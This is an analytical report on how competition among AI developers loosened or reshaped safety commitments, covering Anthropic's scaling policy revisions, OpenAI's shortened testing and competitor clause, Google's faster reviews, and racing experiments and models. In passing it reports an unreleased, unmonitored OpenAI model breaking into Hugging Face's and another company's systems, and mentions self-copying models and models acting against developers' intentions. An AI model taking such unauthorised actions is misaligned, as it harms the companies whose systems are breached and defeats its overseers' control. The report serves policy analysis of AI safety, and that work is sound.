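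The refusal cost little, but it may also have achieved little, since the military quickly found another supplier. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics argued that its agreement allowed a wide range of military uses, including surveillance of American citizens. Anthropic kept its own model out of uses it considered dangerous, which is probably all that one company's refusal could achieve.

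### Why higher levels may cost more

Anthropic expects future safeguards to be harder to put in place. In the February 2026 announcement that also dropped its earlier commitment to pause, it argued that one company might be unable to put in place the safeguards for much more capable models alone. ASL-3 safeguards have to stop criminals, terrorists and less sophisticated insiders, but not a foreign intelligence service that has chosen Anthropic as a target. Safeguards for more dangerous models would probably have to stop such a service too. The research institute RAND defines a security level, SL5, that could withstand top-priority attacks by the most capable institutions. Anthropic quoted RAND's conclusion that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

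Protecting weights from a state would also be a different kind of burden, because it could mean changing how the whole company works. Researchers could make classifiers cheaper because the main expense was computing, much of which turned out to be unnecessary. Anthropic has said that it may eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, which would make it hard to serve millions of customers.

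Anthropic's leaders think its models may well need such security within two years. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to reach it by then without a drastic slowdown. The company would have to pause development, perhaps for years, or offer its models only in very limited settings. At the recent pace of progress, a one-year pause would leave Anthropic with a bigger gap on Epoch AI's index than the one Google closed after 2023. Unlike Google, Anthropic would have no advertising profits to fund it while it caught up.

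This argument could be right even though it suited a company that was giving up a promise. Its forecast is the weaker part, because Anthropic's classifiers became far cheaper within a year, and security might too if AI takes over more of the work. But safeguards can also become more burdensome as models improve. For example, Claude Fable 5's filters were much broader than ASL-3's original ones, which covered only biological weapons.

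OpenAI's experience with Astra that August comes closest to testing Karnofsky's fear that stricter security would slow a developer by years. The slowdown lasted weeks. But OpenAI had set the security requirements itself, and its quick release does not show that the new security would stop a determined state from stealing the model.

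## Which safety commitments were loosened under competition

In February 2026, Anthropic said it had just withdrawn a promise to pause because one company might be unable to meet the strictest safety requirements alone. OpenAI and Google had already loosened commitments of their own. If cautious companies keep up with their rivals partly by becoming less cautious, an account of only who led and who recovered misses that change.

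A company's written policy, conduct and stated reasons don't always match. It can keep a written promise but rush the work it requires, or weaken the promise without changing what it does. Competition caused a change if the company would have kept the rule without a close rival, but rules could also change for other reasons. Some had design faults, such as a danger threshold that nobody could measure. Others depended on governments soon imposing rules on every company, which mostly did not happen. Weak regulation is hard to separate from competition as a cause, because it undermines a promise only when the company has rivals.

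### Google's faster reviews and late documentation

Google changed its AI product reviews within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. In January 2023, The New York Times described an internal presentation in which the company planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted when releasing AI products. Google also set up a "green lane" to speed up approval by the employees who checked new technology for fairness and other ethical issues.

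That April, Bloomberg reported that some of those employees had tried Bard before the launch and called it a "pathological liar", and that one had begged colleagues not to release it. Jen Gennai, who ran the group that reviewed AI products, reportedly overruled members of her team who thought Bard was not ready. She said she had added to their list of risks and passed it to senior executives, who approved a limited experiment.

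Google did not change the text of its AI principles that year, but it applied them faster and accepted more risk. Competition almost fully explains this shift. No law had changed, nobody at Google blamed the design of the principles, and the presentation came a few weeks after the "code red". Some of the earlier delay may have come from bureaucracy rather than care, so faster reviews were not necessarily worse.

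In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a list of uses it had promised not to pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote of a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. They meant competition between countries, but Google also had a commercial interest, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were already offering their models for defense work.

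The following month, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its first model to top Epoch AI's index, without the usual safety documentation. In 2023, Google and six other companies had promised the White House that they would publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, limits and safety tests. Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after the release, around the time OpenAI's o3 took the lead, so for nearly all of Gemini 2.5 Pro's time in first place, outsiders could not read how Google had tested it. Google published a fuller account at the end of April. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking similar commitments it had made at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

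Google replied that the release was experimental, that it had already done the tests, and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. The White House promise did not define when an experiment becomes a release, so Google could make this argument even though anyone could use the model. Competition gave Google a reason to hurry, but weak regulation probably explains the missing model card better. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they release it. Such a rule puts a company at little disadvantage if its rivals have to follow it too.

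### Less time for testing at OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, a day before Google's annual conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that employees had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week, and that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew the results. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives wanted to get ahead of Google, and that safety staff, given nine days, worked up to 20 hours a day. It also reported that a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's rules allowed.

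OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though it admitted the launch was stressful for its teams. In the system card it published that August, it rated GPT-4o's persuasiveness "medium", low enough for release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, then five months old, required tests but set no minimum time for them, so the company could follow its policy and still learn less than it would have from a month of testing. If a rival's conference set the launch date, competition is the obvious explanation for the rush, but a better-designed policy would have made rushing harder.

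Short tests seem to have become normal by 2025. In April of that year, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to examine new models, down from months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one recalled that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Some people testing o3 had less than a week. METR had about three weeks with o3 and said it had done its evaluation in a relatively short time.

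Comparing o3 with GPT-4 exaggerates the decline in testing time, because OpenAI spent part of the long wait before GPT-4's release finishing the product. OpenAI had invited outside safety researchers to apply for access to o3 months before its release. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, said that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can replace a lot of routine testing, but it's less useful for finding dangers that nobody has thought to look for. To find those, testers mostly need time.

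Competition is again the best explanation. In 2025 a leading model typically stayed on top for only weeks, so the lead would have changed several times during a six-month test.

OpenAI also seems to have broken a promise about computing power. In July 2023 it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, after the team's leaders had resigned, that the team never got close to that share and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests. The promise was easy to neglect because OpenAI had never said publicly how it would count the 20%. But computing power was scarce mainly because OpenAI's products needed it too.

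### Policies that depend on what rivals do

On April 15, 2025, the day before it released o3, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework with a competitor clause, a passage that lets a developer change its requirements because of what rivals do. The clause applies if another developer builds or releases a system with dangerous capabilities and does not protect it with comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements on four conditions:

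1. It rigorously confirms that this has happened.
2. It judges that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI reasons that blocking dangerous help in one model adds little protection if a criminal can already get it from another company's model. Google could have said the same about Imagen once anyone could download Stable Diffusion. The fourth condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and it would work between two companies that both followed it, because neither could have weaker safeguards than the other. But a company can easily be more protective than a rival with almost no safeguards. The decision then depends on the second condition, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition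 is met.

OpenAI was not alone in this. The table shows how the three leading companies have made their protections depend on others.

| Policy | When the company may do less | What it must do in return |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | An extreme emergency, for example a clearly bad actor whose reckless progress is about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult governments and explain itself publicly as far as possible |
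| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Nothing specific |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer builds or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Meet the four conditions above |
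| Anthropic, February 2026 | No trigger needed for the strictest safeguards, which are now recommendations to the whole industry | Publish its reasoning, and get its board's approval if comparisons with rivals play a major role |

OpenAI added its clause because of competition, but more to prepare for a problem than to react to one. DeepSeek had released R1 three months earlier without a safety framework, which may have made the problem seem close. OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause since. It added safeguards to ChatGPT agent that July and held Astra back in 2026, even though it might have argued that less careful rivals were close behind.

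In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers that could block a release and said it would address the risk through its rules for users and model behavior. GPT-4o had reportedly exceeded the limit in that category. That may be why OpenAI dropped the category, but a flaw in its design is at least as likely an explanation, because persuasiveness is hard to measure and hard to link to a specific catastrophe.

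### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the strongest promise of the three. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If a model was about to become too dangerous for its existing safeguards, Anthropic would have to stop until it had better ones.

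Anthropic's commitment always had an exception. As the table shows, it was narrow in 2023, and the company widened it a year later so that it no longer required an emergency. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, point out that the wider exception was in a footnote and made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. Yet Anthropic's public summary of the revision gave no sign that the commitment had become weaker. The company wrote that it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

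Most of the earlier changes to the policy were smaller, and some made it stricter. For instance, Anthropic added a threshold in 2024 for models that could speed up AI research. It also loosened several rules and gave its reasons in the policy's list of changes.

| Date | What Anthropic loosened | Its reason | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests at least every six months instead of every three | Frequent testing left too little time for thorough testing | Design fault |
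| October 2024 | A model able to copy itself and survive on its own would no longer trigger ASL-3 automatically | At the levels first considered, this ability did not justify ASL-3 | Design fault |
| March 2025 | No more promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels | Design fault, though the work was also hard and overdue |
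| May 2025 | ASL-3 no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, so they hardly affected the risk | Unclear, because the change came eight days before ASL-3 took effect |

Competition may have caused some of these changes too. A company in no hurry could have tested both often and thoroughly, and finished defining the next level before moving on. But the reasons for the changes are specific and mostly sensible, and none of the changes removed the promise to pause.

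Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) loosened earlier commitments by separating what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to keep ASL-3, or something at least as strong, for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. The old policy had in effect required protecting model weights against theft by states at higher levels, but the new one made this a recommendation to the industry.

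### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic kept a limited duty to delay in an appendix about competitors. The appendix covers three scenarios, two of which concern "highly capable" models. In February 2026 Anthropic defined such models roughly as those able to do or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Its test was whether a model could bring about two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year.

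| Scenario | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | To match or exceed those competitors' protection, and to delay until it can |
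| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The appendix does not require Anthropic to delay if several companies are closely matched and one of them is careless. This is the case that worries people most, and the one in which a company would lose the most ground by being more cautious.

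The duty to delay while ahead may rarely apply either. Anthropic would need clear evidence about models its competitors have not released, and the leading companies have seldom been far apart. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a November report suggesting that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's development. OpenAI published similar, though less alarming, evidence about itself within weeks. Either company would struggle to show that the other was far from a highly capable model.

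### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models, and that promises binding only Anthropic made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He denied that the company was giving in to commercial pressure.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, saw the retreat from pausing as the biggest change in the new version, and thought that regulation strong enough to hold everyone back was unlikely. He also argued that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to decide that a model had not crossed a high threshold, because declaring that it had might force the company to pay for enormously expensive safeguards or stop work. Such a decision would have given the public a false picture of the danger.

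Anthropic also described a measurement problem when it announced the change. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would be a clear signal that would lead other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial it supported gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

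These are real design faults, but they do not explain why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It replaced fixed thresholds with a general argument for safety, and it could still have promised to stop whenever it could not make that argument. Karnofsky's bad incentive comes closer to explaining the change, because any promise that would hurt a company to keep gives it a reason to play down the risk. But keeping this promise would have hurt Anthropic so much mainly because rivals would carry on during a pause. A company with no close competitors could have waited for better security, though it would have lost some revenue.

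Competition best explains this change, and Anthropic expected competition to get worse because regulation was weak. A law requiring every developer to meet the same standard would have removed most of the disadvantage of pausing, at least against domestic rivals. Anthropic complained that safety had gained little support in the federal government. Nine months later, the new measures that Hashim and colleagues describe in California and Congress were still proposals.

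Competition had not forced Anthropic to lower its protections by then. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses alone, "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. The policy still contained that sentence in July of that year. Anthropic was also not trailing when it changed the rule, and its revenue was about to triple in three months. It dropped the promise because of a forecast, shortly before keeping it seemed likely to become expensive.

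That timing doesn't show whether Anthropic acted in good faith. The company may have learned from ASL-3 how hard the higher levels would be and told the public before it reached them. Or it may have enjoyed the credit for a promise while the promise was easy to keep. Either way, it would have acted at about the same time.

### Was it a broken promise?

Many people had understood the old policy as a firm promise that Anthropic would stop if it could not make its models safe, and critics accused the company of breaking that promise. Anthropic's defenders could point out that the footnote contained an exception and that the company had always called the policy a living document.

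GovAI's researchers think that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. That seems right, given how prominently Anthropic used the word "commitment" and where it put the exception. The misunderstanding is harder to excuse because it resembles the earlier dispute over whether Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier, in which people also heard a promise and the company said it had described a strategy.

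Still, Anthropic is not known to have released a model that had reached a danger threshold and lacked the required safeguards. It withdrew the promise before its conditions were met, which did less damage than breaking it in secret would have. But employees who had joined because of the policy, and officials who had used it as a model for laws, lost a commitment they had counted on.

Williams and Freund, speaking for themselves and not GovAI, first reacted rather negatively to the new version but became more positive as they studied it. They compared three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have made it fall behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have encouraged it to claim that it was adding little to the danger. They preferred the third option, which was to drop the promise openly and give the public more information.

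Critics remained worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning, whereas a company can publish a report admitting to high risk and continue its work. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker promise and skip the new reporting. They thought that if, as Anthropic argued, the problem was that companies could not act together, it should have campaigned harder for laws that would make them.

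### What the companies did in 2026

Within six weeks, in April 2026, Anthropic softened the retreat a little by adding to the appendix that it could still hold back a model in other circumstances. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, it wrote that it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the three scenarios did not apply. That does not commit it to anything, and Anthropic called the addition mostly a clarification.

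Other revisions that spring and summer strengthened some commitments and weakened others. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, gained the power to demand outside reviews of the company's risk reports. But Anthropic no longer had to show the complete reports to all staff with normal clearance. It had to show them to at least 200 people and give the rest a version with minimal cuts. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive for a fast-growing company to share so widely.

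Then, in November, Anthropic held back even though no rule clearly required it to. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company had stopped general releases of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. It had also delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the main purposes were to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

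Anthropic also announced an experimental 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier. During that time it will not use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, six weeks amounts to about 1.6 points. That is less than the margin by which most 2025 leaders passed the previous leader, but enough to matter when two companies are level, as Anthropic and OpenAI were that month. If work on other parts of the model continued, the real loss will be smaller.

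In 2023, Google relaxed its practice while keeping its principles. Anthropic instead relaxed its policy and, nine months later, did roughly what the old policy might have required. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, so competitors and regulators can't base plans on it as they could on a promise.

Anthropic had another reason to look careful that month. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, describe a public statement about Anthropic's risk-taking that appeared the day before the company's share sale and gathered more than 1,000 signatures. Their organization, the Center for AI Safety, led the statement, so they were not neutral observers. Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks later. Such a delay takes planning, so the statement probably did not cause it, but it may have influenced how prominently Anthropic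 publicized it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He thinks good practices spread because other companies want to attract the same recruits, and that they spread faster from a company in front. He admits being in front also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes does not. He also notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still set an example. If so, Anthropic has less excuse for refusing to fall behind.

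On August 18, 2026, during the Astra slowdown, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, having decided that the policy no longer fitted its models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, notes that OpenAI had used the framework to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release. But the model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released, and OpenAI was not monitoring it, having underestimated what it could do.

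A design fault in OpenAI's framework explains this rewrite better than competition does, because rules centered on a model's release miss much of what can go wrong earlier. OpenAI's first steps made its practice stricter. It now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning on its most capable models, aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behavior, and accepts a computing overhead of about 20%. No replacement for the framework seems to have appeared by early December, and on September 1 OpenAI still used the existing one to classify Astra as Critical. It is therefore too early to tell whether the competitor clause will survive, or in what form.

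It is also unclear who will apply the new rules. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. But OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *Openai preparedness team*.

### Commitments that spread or held

While the leading companies were making their promises more conditional, more companies adopted written safety policies. Eleven other companies have published frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI published its framework within three months of Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind within eight. Anthropic claims some credit for this, and its example probably helped. But many of the others published theirs around February 2025, the deadline companies had accepted at the Seoul summit, so government pressure also played a large part.

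The frameworks vary in how much they demand, and a company can adopt a weak one while giving up almost nothing. Competition therefore does little to discourage companies from having a framework, but it makes a framework harder to follow when it requires a company to stop.

ASL-3 is a better example of a commitment that Anthropic kept, because it required money and staff time. It stayed in force through every revision after May 2025, and Anthropic now promises to maintain it whatever its competitors do. OpenAI was paying for similar safeguards within two months, so Anthropic had little to gain by dropping its own. Anthropic had also made the classifiers used in these safeguards much cheaper by the time it renewed the promise.

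Anthropic has so far kept the new promises it made in place of the pause. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, devotes more than 60 pages to the danger that the company's models might act against its intentions. Anthropic also has to publish safety goals and report its progress on them. One goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it reached this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Both promises rely mostly on Anthropic's own reporting, and neither would require it to give up a lead.

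Some of these voluntary policies now have legal force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. New York and the European Union have adopted related rules. These laws make it riskier for a company to quietly ignore its own policy, but they also give it a reason to promise less. Anthropic keeps its legal obligations in a separate document from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under SB 53, a developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

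## Experiments and models of how trailing affects safety choices

Google sped up its safety reviews after ChatGPT put it behind, and Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because it expected pausing to put it behind. Since trailing can make a company less cautious and caution can also make it trail, a comparison of careful and careless companies mixes the two effects. xAI, for example, started last and disclosed little testing. It may have skipped tests to catch up, in which case being behind explains its carelessness.

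The effect of trailing is hard to isolate from company histories, because companies don't fall behind at random. ChatGPT's launch put Google behind, but it also showed how many people wanted a chatbot and made a second flawed one seem less scandalous. Some researchers have therefore used experiments and mathematical models.

### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had pairs of people play rival companies online. The rules build on *To regulate or not* (2019), a model Han helped develop in which developers who ignore safety procedures save money and move faster. The researchers recruited 471 people and analyzed the choices of 338, of whom 44% were South African. The Future of Life Institute gave Han funding for the study.

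In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. If both chose safe, each earned one point for the round, and if both chose unsafe, each earned two. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

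Unsafe choices also created a risk of losing everything earned in the race. The risk equaled the share of rounds in which a player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. Losers did not face this risk. The table uses the researchers' formulas to show average earnings, in points, for players who make the same choice in every round.

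| Choices in every round | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 59 each | 59 each | 59 each |
| Unsafe against a safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe against an unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both unsafe | 61 each | 27 each | 7 each |

In the two riskier groups, players did best when both stayed safe. But a player whose rival was always unsafe earned more by being unsafe too, about five times as much in the 60% group and slightly more in the 90% group.

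### What the players did

Players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the other groups. Both preregistered predictions failed. People were no safer at 90% than at 60%, and those who took bigger gambles in a separate task were no more likely to choose the unsafe option. The finding about falling behind came from a later search of the data for other patterns, so it needs confirmation in a new experiment.

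The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. In one version of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high when the opponent had just made one.

The effect of position was weaker, and the paper's title overstates it. Fernández Domingos and Han report that players who were behind tended to choose unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but they give no overall percentage for either group. Their regressions support this only in some situations. After a round in which both players had been safe, each additional step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, which would turn a 50% chance into 57%. This result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. After a player's own unsafe choice, the pattern reversed, and players who were further ahead were slightly more likely to choose unsafe again.

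Reverse causation is also a problem in this experiment. Both players started level, and a player could fall behind only by choosing safe more often than the opponent. The players who trailed were therefore already the more cautious ones, which may have hidden some of the effect of trailing. A better test would start one player, picked at random, a few steps behind.

The researchers also built a simulation with four simple strategies. Always Safe and Always Unsafe never change. Conditionally Safe starts safe and Conditionally Antisocial Safe starts unsafe, and both then copy the opponent's last move. Simulated players tend to switch to strategies that earn more and occasionally try one at random.

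When the simulated players strongly favor strategies that earn more, Always Unsafe dominates at a maximum risk of 10%. At 60%, the dominant strategy is to start unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90%, it is to start safe and then copy. Always Safe never lasts, because an opponent can choose unsafe once, copy its safe choices from then on, and win by half a step at almost no risk. But this version predicts hardly any unsafe choices at 90%, where real players chose unsafe more than half the time. The researchers got a better fit by making the simulated players much less consistent. None of the four strategies depends on who is ahead, so the fit supports copying but provides no evidence about the effect of trailing.

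### Racing to the Precipice

In the best-known model of an AI race, the leader is the one who takes the risks. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. It has four main variables:

- **Capability (c):** how good a team is at building AI, a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- **Safety (s):** the precautions a team chooses, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety.
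- **Enmity (e):** how much a team minds losing, from 0 if it does not care who wins to 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- **Number of teams (n).**

The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. With probability s the AI works, which is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake, the second team must set its safety Δ lower than the leader's, which gives it a payoff of s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s × (1 − e). The leader chooses the highest level of safety at which overtaking does not pay, where the two are equal:

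s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1.

With an enmity of 0.5, a leader ahead by 0.5 can be completely safe, but a leader ahead by only 0.1 chooses a safety of 0.2 and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. Anthropic's current policy similarly promises one kind of delay only while the company has a significant lead.

In this model, more enmity increases the danger, and more teams usually do too. The danger falls if capability matters more than cutting corners. Surprisingly, knowledge increases the danger. The table gives the chance of disaster from the model's formulas when enmity is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 2.

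| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

When teams know only their own capability, the least capable teams take the most risks. This result is closer to the idea that trailing makes developers careless, although these teams do not know whether they are trailing.

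### How much of the danger comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing AI developers. Each devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research and decides how to split the rest between making AI more capable and serving customers. The race starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

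In Gan's model, developers at full speed spend half their computing power on capability, finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard over the period. Slowing down usually lowers H because it gives safety research more time.

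A developer has two reasons to go faster than would be best for all three. It counts only a third of the hazard it adds, and it wants the commercial prize for leading the market. Arriving a year before two level rivals raises its chance of winning the prize from 33% to 55%. It will accept another month's delay only if that lowers H by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

Here N is the number of developers (3), r is the monthly discount rate (0.0025), κ is how much a month's head start matters (0.075), and π is the prize's share of what the developers stand to gain (0.5). The result is about 0.083, of which 0.075 comes from the prize. Under a rule that set one pace for everyone, a reduction of only 0.0025 would justify the delay.

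| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| They compete for the prize but count all the hazard they add | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| They count a third of the hazard, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| A common rule sets the pace | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

In Gan's model, when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, racing adds 69 percentage points of risk compared with the common rule. Removing the competition for the prize first eliminates 91% of that added risk. If developers already count all the hazard they add, removing the competition accounts for only 39% of it, and the average of the two figures is 65%. The order matters because a developer that ignores two-thirds of the hazard responds three times as strongly to the prize as one that counts all of it. When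 the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, removing the competition accounts for 69% of the added risk if done first and 20% if done second, for an average of 44%.

These estimates depend heavily on how Gan set up the calculation. Gan assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability, then chose κ to make that the equilibrium. Gan therefore attributed to the prize whatever the other motives could not explain. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ produces that equilibrium. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10% for the chance of catastrophe, though not specifically for an all-out race.

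In the model, if one developer alone cut its capability share from 50% to 10%, its rivals would cut theirs only to 46%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 68%. If a common rule held every developer to 10%, that chance would fall to 52%. By Gan's formulas, the developer acting alone would finish about ten months after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would drop from 33% to about 19%.

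### Google and OpenAI compared with the predictions

The experiment and the models disagree about who has most reason to take risks.

| Source | Who is under most pressure |
|---|---|
| Fernández Domingos and Han | A player who is behind after a round in which both were safe, or whose rival has just been unsafe |
| Armstrong and colleagues, capabilities known | A leader with a close rival |
| Gan | A developer level with its rivals |
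| Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* | The faster developer, before its first release |

In Gan's model, developers choose one pace and keep it, so they cannot react to falling behind. But the formulas imply that a month's head start is worth most to a developer with a one-in-three chance of winning, and less to one far ahead or far behind. The size of the lead matters in a similar way in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two countries. Racing multiplies either country's odds of winning by the same factor, which changes its chance of winning most when the two are nearly level.

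Google's hurried launch of Bard fits the experiment best. Google had been cautious, it was behind, and its rival had just released a flawed product. Because these conditions coincided, we can't tell from this case whether Google was reacting to its position or copying OpenAI. The launch doesn't fit Qi's model, in which a follower can take its time once the leader has released, because the leader gets a fixed share of the market for being first. Google evidently thought the market was still open, and it had a search business to defend.

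OpenAI's slowdown over Astra in August 2026 is harder to explain with these theoretical models. Its best public AI model was then within a point of Anthropic's on Epoch AI's index. Armstrong and colleagues would expect a leader in such a close race to take few precautions, and in Gan's model the incentive to pursue the prize would be near its strongest. OpenAI may have felt able to wait because it knew that Astra was better than anything on the market.

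OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September in response to concerns from its researchers, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). OpenAI's AI models had just broken into another company's systems, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's own safety policy required the slowdown. None of the research models of how trailing affects safety choices include these reasons.

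OpenAI led the index then, so both decisions fit the idea that companies near the front can be more cautious. But OpenAI was also leading in May 2024, when it reportedly compressed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week to get ahead of Google. That fits the models in which leaders feel the most pressure.

### How far the assumptions fit real companies

Studies that give the race a finish line make falling behind look worse than it has been so far. In the experiment, the final prize was 100 points, while the rounds themselves usually brought in fewer than 20. Armstrong and colleagues' model ends with the first powerful AI, and Gan's awards one prize. Real companies have repeatedly lost and regained the lead, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue without having the top model. A company that expects another chance to lead has less reason to take risks to win now. A finish line would be a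 more realistic assumption if AI started to automate its own development and the leader could pull away permanently.

The experiment probably also exaggerates how much faster a company can move by being unsafe. Unsafe players moved 50% faster, whereas Anthropic's cheaper classifiers add only about 1% to computing costs, and skipping them would barely speed up a release. Skipping months of testing would save much more time, but some safety work, such as RLHF, also improves the product. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cites the experiment but cautions that legal liability and the benefits of reliable systems can make competition less harmful to safety.

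In the experiment, only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who was behind risked less by making an unsafe choice. Real developers can suffer setbacks while behind, as Google did when Bard's mistake about a telescope contributed to a fall in its parent company's share price. In Gan's model, a catastrophe hurts every developer, which fits the gravest dangers better than it fits a chatbot's embarrassing error.

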